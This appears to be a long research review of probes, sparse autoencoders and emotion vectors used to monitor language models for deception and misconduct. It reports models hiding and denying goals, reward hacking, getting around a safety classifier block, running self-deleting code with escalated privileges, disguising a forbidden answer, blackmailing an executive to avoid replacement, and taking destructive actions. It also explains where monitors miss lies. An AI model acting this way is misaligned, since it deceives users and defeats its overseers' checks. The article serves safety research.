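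Hollinsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that the dataset is largely artificial, and that models other than the ones being probed wrote nearly all of it. Their organisation, FAR.AI, followed up on November 9 with *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. Researchers can use it to test whether probes trained on these scenarios detect deception and sabotage, and how well the FIBS probes work on them as models get larger. The scenarios are more like real work, but they are entirely synthetic, so they can't establish how often a probe would raise false alarms in a company's actual traffic.

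### Lies that leave no trace in the transcript

Sabotage is visible in an agent's actions, so probes would be more valuable if they could catch introspective falsehoods, where the same words can be honest or a lie depending on the model. The FIBS probes were trained almost entirely on contextual falsehoods, so catching introspective ones would suggest that they had learned something more general than how to spot contradictions in a text.

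One test resembled the hint experiments of 2025. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a misleading hint and collected cases where the model switched its answer without mentioning the hint to the user. Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often repeat their government's position. Except on the smallest model, all four probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. The political test was somewhat easier than real monitoring because the researchers discarded answers their judge did not consider clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

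The most demanding test used eight model organisms, all versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each had a hidden goal, such as inventing citations on questions about AI safety, and had learned to deny it. The researchers asked each one about its own goal and about goals it did not have. In the pair described earlier, the probe had to rely on a difference between the models that did not appear in what they wrote.

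The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for one trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that this organism may not have believed it had the goal in that context. Its AUROC rose to 93% when they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, a low AUROC could mean either that detection failed or that the model lacked the belief.

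The probe showed a more serious weakness on a model organism called Bird Labs. The researchers trained this model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. When the model denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%. When it denied the goal to free-tier users, the probe caught only 2%, no better than flagging transcripts at random. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that does not "believe" it has the goal. An audit could therefore miss the problem if it never triggers the harmful persona.

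A much simpler method did about as well on these organisms. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "No" and "Yes". This self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe. The model's next-token scores evidently contained much of the information that the probe found, and using them did not require the probe's 163,016 labelled transcripts. However, the probes clearly outperformed self-report on agent sabotage at the 1% cutoff.

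The researchers' choice of test cases also limits the result. They kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not, then removed the chain of thought and ran the probe. This shows that a probe can replace written reasoning that is missing, but not that it can catch a lie when the written reasoning looks innocent, which is the case a mismatch detector is meant to handle.

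Seven of the organisms came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a few months earlier. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two kinds of probe and two other detectors on 31 models prompted to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, but both probes performed much worse on the study's 13 trained organisms. They concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. The better results with FIBS suggest that the training data was part of the problem, but the Bird Labs result is a reason to remain cautious.

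### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Some kinds of misconduct are so common that a probe can be useful without a very low false positive rate. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire studied reward hacking in three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the models reward hacked in 50–96% of their runs on three common benchmarks for agents. These runs include behaviour ranging in seriousness from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

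Goodfire's researchers used a difference in means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what this direction represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information in its output to cheat later.

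These examples are good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, since neither passage has much in common with the code used to find the direction. They also show that the direction can be active when a model is only reading about cheating. An agent asked to look for exploitable flaws in a test suite might well activate it while doing honest work.

According to Goodfire, its probes detect the signal effectively, generalise well beyond their training data, and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. The company sells an interpretability product called Silico, including a version for language models, so it has a financial interest in concluding that activation monitoring works. Still, the uses it proposes are sensible. A developer could stop a training run while a hack is in progress, or find tasks that often trigger the probes and repair any that are broken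 or impossible. Rewarding a model directly for not triggering the probes would be riskier, because the model might learn to cheat in a way the probes miss.

A probe's alarms are more likely to be correct when misconduct is common. Suppose half of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, and a probe flags half of those runs and 1% of the rest. It would raise 250 correct alarms and 5 false ones.

### False alarms over long tasks

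Agents take many steps, and each step can trigger a false alarm. In the SHADE-Arena tests, the three largest agents averaged about 34 steps per run. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in about 29% of honest runs of that length. Errors probably cluster in a few unusual runs, which would lower this share. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set each cutoff on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false positive rate. This guaranteed the 1% rate in their test, but does not guarantee it in a new setting. They list false positives as a likely problem for real deployments.

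*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools under pressure, shows how much deception a probe can miss when its cutoff is strict. The researchers replayed transcripts of Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a false positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9% at the 2% rate.

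The probe used activations from a model that was only processing Gemini's transcripts, so it could not have been detecting Gemini's private knowledge. It must have found signs of deception in the text, as a text monitor does. A company could still use such a probe to cheaply screen the output of models whose activations it cannot access. The result also means that a high AUROC is not enough to show that a probe has found something hidden.

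Someone has to investigate each alarm, usually by checking the transcript, and if the text shows no sign of deception, the score gives the reviewer no further evidence to examine. More labelled examples can reduce a probe's errors on the kinds of deception researchers thought to include. But Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, so a probe might entirely miss a form that is not in its training data.

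## The view that activations should be decomposed into labelled features

Researchers can train a probe only for something they have already thought of, because they need labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a large sample of a model's activations without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. If the dictionary contains features for secrecy or for getting around a rule, researchers can monitor them in new transcripts, including those with kinds of misconduct that no dataset of lies covers.

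The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A model could do this by giving concepts nearly perpendicular directions. The slight overlap between directions causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is meant to recover these directions and identify which few are present at each token.

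*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found the Golden Gate Bridge and scam-email features described earlier. Its three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, also included features for secrecy, manipulation, sudden betrayal, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The researchers did not find these features alarming in themselves, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal would be expected to represent it. They were more interested in when such features activate.

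### Training the dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a score for each feature i:

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a list of weights and b_i is a constant, and training sets both. The formula is the same as for a linear probe, except that negative scores become zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction d_i by its score and adding everything to a constant vector c:

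x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + …)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second penalizes the SAE for using many features or high scores, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖d_i‖, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every score and lengthening every direction to compensate.

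Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: files, with direction (1, 0); rules, with direction (0, 1); and secrecy, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, each b_i is −0.2, and c is zero.

| Activation | Files | Rules | Secrecy | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | (1.8, 0.8) |
| (−1.8, −2.4) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | (−1.68, −2.24) |
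| (0.2, −2.4) | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28) |

With λ at 0.1, the second activation has a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.28, for a total loss of 0.32. An SAE without the secrecy feature could describe the same activation with two other features, pointing along (−1, 0) and (0, −1), for a total loss of 0.46. The penalty therefore favours a single feature for a combination that comes up often, which is why researchers hope the features will match concepts the model uses.

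The third activation is the sum of twice the files direction and three times the secrecy direction, which partly cancel out. The SAE misses files entirely and gives secrecy a score of 1.6, compared with 2.8 for three times the secrecy direction alone. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for nearly perpendicular directions, but some overlap remains.

Templeton and colleagues found millions of features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any one token. Activations rebuilt from these features missed up to 35% of the variation in the originals. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all would take much more compute than training the model.

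Accurate reconstruction doesn't establish that an SAE has found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a test on synthetic activations built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Researchers can't run the same check on a real language model because they don't know its true features.

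### Giving a feature its label

A new feature has only a number. To label it, researchers usually start with the texts that activate it most strongly. For feature 268,551 in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, these texts included a line about a "black-ops response", a remark about donating to a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a complaint that secret court orders can compel companies to act. The researchers labelled the feature "secrecy or discreetness".

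Researchers can also calculate which output tokens become more likely when the feature's direction is present. A third method uses contrastive pairs, which are two texts that differ mainly in whether they involve a given concept. The features whose scores change most between the two texts are candidates for that concept. Researchers using this method start with a concept and search for a matching feature, which is the reverse of the first method.

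Steering tests whether the label fits the feature's effect on behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy feature at five times its highest natural value, Claude used its scratchpad to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. They also studied a small falsehood that Claude told without steering. When a user asked it to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in its context. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this reply. Amplifying that feature made Claude reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it.

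The researchers then had Claude 3 Opus grade how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the label of each of four features. The texts with the strongest activations matched very well, while weak activations often came from loosely related subjects. They found it much harder to measure sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. This is a serious gap for monitoring. A strong activation of a secrecy feature may be good evidence that secrecy is somehow involved, but the feature could still be inactive during many secretive acts, as most deception features were in the lying game in *The Secret Agenda*.

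In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues also built a simple probe by subtraction, using the same examples they had used to find a feature. They could not tell from the top-activating texts what the probe directions represented, and steering with them mostly failed. They counted this in favour of SAEs, at least when examples are scarce. Goodfire later used the same kind of subtraction to find a direction for reward hacking, and its top-activating texts were interpretable, so a probe may be as easy to interpret as an SAE feature when there are enough good examples.

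### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used labelled features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It had never applied this kind of monitoring at such a scale. The process had six steps:

1. Researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way up the model.
2. They listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated system wrote contrastive pairs for these concepts, which the researchers used to find matching features. They added other features that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.
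3. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
4. They flagged transcripts using the 99th-percentile cutoff described earlier.
5. A system built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed those with innocent causes, such as reading or fiction.
6. They filtered the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst.

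The fifth step is necessary because each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, and the flags from many features add up. If 20 features activate independently, the chance that an ordinary transcript triggers at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

If 20 features each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts independently, about 1,800 out of 10,000 transcripts would need an explanation. Real features are not independent, so the share could range from 1%, if all 20 always flagged the same transcripts, to 20%, if no two ever flagged the same one. Features for secrecy and evasion probably often activate together, which would lower the share, but a varied list of concepts will still produce many harmless flags. Grouping similar flags lets a reviewer dismiss several hundred crime stories with one decision.

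Grouping can also discard the most important cases. The system presumably uses the transcript to determine why a feature activated, so it may treat the activation as noise if the text looks completely innocent. The pipeline is therefore better suited to finding conduct that looks wrong once someone points it out than intent that leaves no trace in the text.

The episodes Anthropic published are mostly of the first kind. In one, the model searched the file system until it found information about how its task would be scored, and a "strategic manipulation" feature activated during the search. In another, the model could not complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it found another way to run commands on the computer. Features for stealthy investigation and security bypass activated as it did so.

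The third episode is a better argument for features. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, and a text monitor looking for cheating could easily have passed over it. But a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing activated while the model considered emptying the files. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline uncovered, but never used the features as a direct training signal.

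### The blocked permission

In the case of the blocked permissions flag, discussed earlier, how much we can learn from the features depends on when they activated. A policy-violation feature activated when the model first tried to include the dangerous flag, and again when it acknowledged that the safety classifier was right to stop it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model really did recognise that the action was not allowed. Later, while the model wrote the comment describing its workaround, features for evasion and secrecy activated, along with a second policy-violation feature.

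The comment itself looked innocuous, but the wider transcript showed the model accepting the block and then immediately planning a way around it. A text monitor reading that transcript might have flagged this without the features.

Anthropic's conclusion that the model represented its workaround as legitimate is plausible, but it relies on the activation verbalizer's descriptions of the moment when the classifier first blocked the model. The secrecy features activated later, and a model could represent a task as legitimate while representing a particular step as something to hide. The classifier's objection was also still in the model's context, so some of the policy-violation activity may have been a response to that objection rather than to the plan.

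The safety classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then stopped and wrote a clean script. Anthropic could use the features alone to justify reviewing the episode, but not to decide whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

### Two cover-ups

Two other transcripts, from employees' coding sessions with earlier versions of the model, contain stronger evidence of concealment. Anthropic says such cases were rare and that it has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

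In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It called the approach "sneaky" in its own text, while features for backdoors and malware were active. It also designed the code to delete itself after running, and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. That explanation was technically reasonable, but features for strategic manipulation activated during the clean-up, and another for concealed or deceptive actions activated as the model wrote the line that triggered the code. The verbalizer described the clean-up as a way to avoid detection. The features gave reason to doubt a specific innocent explanation, which is more useful than a general warning about secrecy.

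In the other transcript, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error so that the answer would not look suspiciously precise.

No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model saw the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. Features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" activated while the model reasoned that it had not meant to look. Features for avoiding suspicion activated as it chose the margin of error.

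A single score for the whole transcript would have hidden this change from accident to cover-up. However, the evidence for the accident is weaker than the evidence for the cover-up, because it relies on features not activating. The model also wrote in its chain of thought that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a competent text monitor should have caught this cover-up without the features.

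### When a warning feature prevents the act

Amplifying a feature for unsafe conduct can reduce that conduct, even though amplification should increase the conduct if the feature causes it. Anthropic tested this on a transcript in which the model lacked the credentials for a coding task and searched for them in places it should not have. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, and in many cases the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

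Suppressing the same feature also reduced the search, but this time the model did not refuse or mention any danger. It continued by ordinary means without considering the risky method. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it.

The researchers' explanation is that such features carry both the idea of a forbidden act, which can make the act more likely, and a negative connotation, which at high strength leads to refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all for negative, agitated emotions, but this is thin evidence for the explanation because the cosine similarity for the three closest was only 0.13 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The steering results are more convincing because they show directly that one feature can push behaviour either way.

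A very high monitor score could therefore come from a model that is about to commit a violation or from one that is about to refuse. The pipeline's threshold selects the highest scores, so it may well pick up both. A developer also can't assume that permanently suppressing a "bad" feature would make a model safer, since the feature may help the model detect danger.

Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often shifted during post-training, so the results of a steering test on one version of a model may not hold for the next. The researchers also had little success using features to explain why some kinds of misconduct had become more common. In some cases they did better by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misconduct.

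### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind had also invested heavily in SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team tested whether features were at least about as good as simpler tools at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on unfamiliar ones with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless test requests only looked dangerous, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a harmful question.

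The researchers expected probes that use features to do well on the unfamiliar requests. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it might learn accidental patterns from its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better on the unfamiliar requests, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted it and worked on similar requests, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

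The sparse autoencoder (SAE) lost some of the relevant information before anyone chose a feature. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations. The difference on familiar requests was under 0.003, so a test on familiar requests alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

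Detecting harmful intent in a user's request differs from detecting deception by a model, but the team noted that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods under difficult conditions where the researchers thought SAEs should have an advantage. SAE probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong simple method to compare them with. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two are not fully independent.

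The DeepMind team did have one success with their SAE, which helped them find a flaw in their training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless training data contained questions, while the harmful data contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, for example by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

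Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others. They could not tell whether the method or the current dictionaries were at fault. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or it might do so but the SAE had learned that combination badly or missed it.

### What supporters of SAEs answer

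Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that DeepMind had chosen the wrong test. The experiment tested whether a classifier works better on unfamiliar data when it depends on only a few concepts, and that could be false even with a perfect dictionary. In his view, a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

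Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where researchers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as correct, or the answer it predicts the user will think is correct. If the two are usually the same, labelled examples that separate them are hard to collect, and a probe trained on the available examples could learn either. Readable features might let a researcher tell which of the two the model is using.

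Marks's main demonstration used a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Researchers removed the gender-related features without needing data that isolated gender. Marks acknowledged, however, that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

A DeepMind researcher doubted that the problem would arise often in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The FIBS probes support this view for false statements, because Hollinsworth and colleagues could construct matching honest and dishonest cases on a large scale. They support it less for intent, which the FIBS labels don't cover. Marks's argument is strongest on intent, but no one has yet shown that a dictionary contains a feature for deceptive intent separate from features for deception as a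 topic.

Both sides agree that SAEs can suggest hypotheses. The title of one paper cited in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. By that standard, the Mythos Preview pipeline used SAEs partly for the wrong purpose. Most of its concepts came from a list that researchers had written in advance, and they could have trained probes on the same contrastive pairs. Only the features they added after studying individual transcripts took advantage of SAEs' ability to reveal unknown concepts.

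### Later system cards

By June 2026, Anthropic had switched to probes for finding known problems, and had largely replaced feature labels with sentences for exploring what a flagged activation might mean. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the company trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking and other concerns, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. An investigator built on Claude then examined the concerning transcripts, mainly with a newer kind of activation verbalizer called a natural language autoencoder.

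The researchers did try SAEs on one problem they had not managed to define neatly in advance. During training, the model sometimes seemed to represent that something would grade its work, usually without mentioning this in its text. The verbalizer detected this "grader awareness", and directions obtained from contrastive pairs supported the finding, but the SAEs did not detect it. Anthropic suggests that either the dictionary had no suitable features or the procedure for interpreting them was inadequate, and that both problems probably arise because grader awareness is made up of several simpler concepts.

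This failure also matters for detecting deception. Hiding a mistake from a user involves representing the mistake, what the user believes and how the user would react. A dictionary may contain a feature for each of these but none for the combination. Anthropic thinks better-targeted training data for the SAE, or better data for interpreting its features, might help.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) again uses the natural language autoencoder to look for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. Work elsewhere still uses SAEs as monitors. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (November 2026) applies them to conversation topics, which are easier to detect than hidden intent because they usually show in the text.

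## The view that emotion vectors give early warning

Anthropic has proposed watching for the conditions that tend to come before misconduct, whereas a deception probe looks for the misconduct itself. For example, an agent that has failed the same task twenty times may be more likely to cheat, and a person reading its log might well call the situation desperate. If the model's activations contain a reliable sign of desperation, a monitor could respond to it without a list of every possible way to cheat.

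Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests measuring the activation of emotion vectors, for concepts such as "desperate" and "calm", during training and use, so that a spike prompts closer scrutiny of what the model writes. A monitor can use these measurements whether or not the model feels anything.

### Building vectors from stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the full paper behind that proposal, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character experiencing it. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

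As in the simplest probes, the vector for an emotion e is a difference between two averages:

v_e = m_e − m

Here m_e is the average activation over stories about e, and m is the average of m_e over all the emotions. Suppose there were only two emotions, with average activations of (3, 1, 4) for "desperate" and (1, 1, 2) for "calm". Then m is (2, 1, 3) and the desperate vector is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting m removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction.

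Some vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that account for half of the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from every vector. If neutral text varied mainly in the third number, the desperate vector in the example would become (1, 0, 0). The main findings also held without this step.

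Emotions are attractive to work with because a model can write labelled stories about them in bulk, while good examples of deception are hard to collect. The method is also easy to copy. Anthropic released no code, but *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* rebuilds the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

### What the vectors respond to

A vector made this way might respond only to emotional words. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, and varied only the amount. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In one version, the user says that they feel great and the pain is gone, yet in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The vectors evidently responded to what the number meant rather than to the user's cheerful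 tone.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors predict the model's choices. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated more strongly with preference also had larger effects when used for steering.

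The arrangement of the vectors is weaker evidence. Their main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect that a simple analysis of the emotion words alone might give a similar result.

Emotion vector scores at the last token before the model's answer correlated at 0.87 with scores during the first 20 tokens of the answer, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. A monitor could therefore predict the answer's emotional tone before the model starts writing it. However, this result comes from only eight prompts, and predicting emotional tone is very different from predicting misconduct.

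The vectors are also local, meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant at the current token, regardless of whose it is. The same fear vector activates for a frightened user, a frightened character in a story and the assistant's own predicament. The vectors would therefore cause false alarms when the model is reading text or dealing with fiction, as SAE features do.

### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

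In Anthropic's best-known test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first activated while the model read other people's desperate emails. It activated again as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive.

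Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across such scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72% when Anthropic steered the model towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% with the opposite steering. The released version rarely chooses blackmail.

Other emotions had less orderly effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering against "nervous" also increased blackmail, so a monitor that detected only rising distress would miss a model that became more dangerous as its nervousness fell.

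In another set of tests, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers faster than any correct solution could. After a legitimate attempt failed, the model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked while the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. The model cheated in about 5% to 70% of cases, depending on how the researchers steered with this vector. Steering with the "calm" vector reduced cheating.

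The most important result for comparing text with activations is that an emotion vector can change the model's behaviour without changing the tone of its text. When the researchers lowered "calm", the model cheated more and its text showed obvious agitation, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Raising "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning looked composed and methodical. A reader judging the model's state by its tone would notice the agitation but miss the desperation in those cases.

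However, text that sounds calm can still show that the model misbehaved. The shortcut was still in the code, where a text monitor could find it by checking whether the solution would work on other lists. The researchers had also added the desperation artificially. When desperation arises on its own, the text may well reveal it.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other models either. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, reports blackmail in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% of runs with desperation added, 91% with calm subtracted and 82% with calm added. All three changes are in the expected direction. The high starting rate limits how much steering could increase blackmail, but it doesn't explain why adding calm lowered the rate by only four points.

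### Desperation and calm in Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the same method to Claude Mythos Preview and found a similar pattern in failed tasks. In one, the model was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The "desperate" vector rose steadily during the model's genuine attempts and fell when it settled for a trivial case by setting the free variables to zero. The vector spiked again when the model briefly doubted this approach. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

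In another task, the model needed a command-line tool that returned no output. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, and the "desperate" vector rose across 847 attempts to get around the problem. The model finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer. Rising desperation therefore doesn't always end in a false answer, and these episodes are too few to show how often it does. The desperation was also visible in the text, since the model wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Anthropic says the text frequently reflected the negative emotion in these episodes.

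The findings on destructive actions fit less well with the idea that desperation is a warning sign. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something irreversible without permission, such as overwriting a colleague's work or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive step and had the model continue it many times while they steered the model.

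Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering with frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made it deliberate more and do less damage. Without steering, positive emotion was also higher on average, and negative emotion lower, before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks.

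The calm vector reduced blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5, but vectors for near-synonyms of calm increased destruction in Mythos Preview. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different, but they do rule out an alarm that simply treats distress as dangerous and calm as safe.

Monitoring for positive emotion would also produce many false alarms. When Anthropic classified the emotional tone of Claude.ai conversations with its existing models, it counted 40.6% as positive, mostly because the model had helped someone. Another 1.7% were negative, and 97% of those involved both a failed task and criticism from the user. These figures come from text, not activations, but they suggest that a distress alarm would mainly detect failing tasks and a contentment alarm would often go off during ordinary work.

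Anthropic also looked for negative emotion that Mythos Preview represented but did not express. It asked the model 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, then compared emotion vector scores with another language model's ratings of the answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. When the vector scores indicated more negative emotion than the ratings did, the model was often describing an emotion without expressing it. In one answer it wrote about "something that functions like resistance". The rater gave this 1.2 out of 10 for negative expression, but activations for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their average. Such a mismatch can arise from what the model is writing about, so it isn't necessarily a sign of hidden emotion.

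### Emotions or situations

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, argues that the results have another possible explanation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) sets out two hypotheses.

According to the functional-emotion hypothesis, the model has representations that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. On this view, desperation narrows the range of actions the model considers and makes extreme ones more likely. If this is right, developers should monitor desperation and train models to stay calm.

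According to the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents the structure of its situation: how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is likely to be watching, how many actions are available and whether it can undo them. It then continues in the way that is typical of such situations in its training data. Because people describe situations in emotional language, emotion vectors partly correlate with these representations. But they capture only part of them, and a monitor that uses only emotion vectors misses anything orthogonal to all 171.

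In the toy model with three numbers, suppose that every emotion vector has 0 as its third number, and that "desperate" is (1, 0, 0). If concealment has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), moving an activation five units that way adds (3, 0, 4). The desperate score rises by 3, so an emotion monitor detects part of the change but misses the larger component. If concealment instead has the direction (0, 0, 1), the same move adds (0, 0, 5) and no emotion score changes, however strongly the model represents hiding something.

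Peiris points out that "paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" a personality trait, yet steering with either made Mythos Preview more careful. Both might just move the model towards treating its situation as risky. Desperation in the failed tasks also fell as soon as the model had a way forward, legitimate or not. A representation of having no options left would behave the same way.

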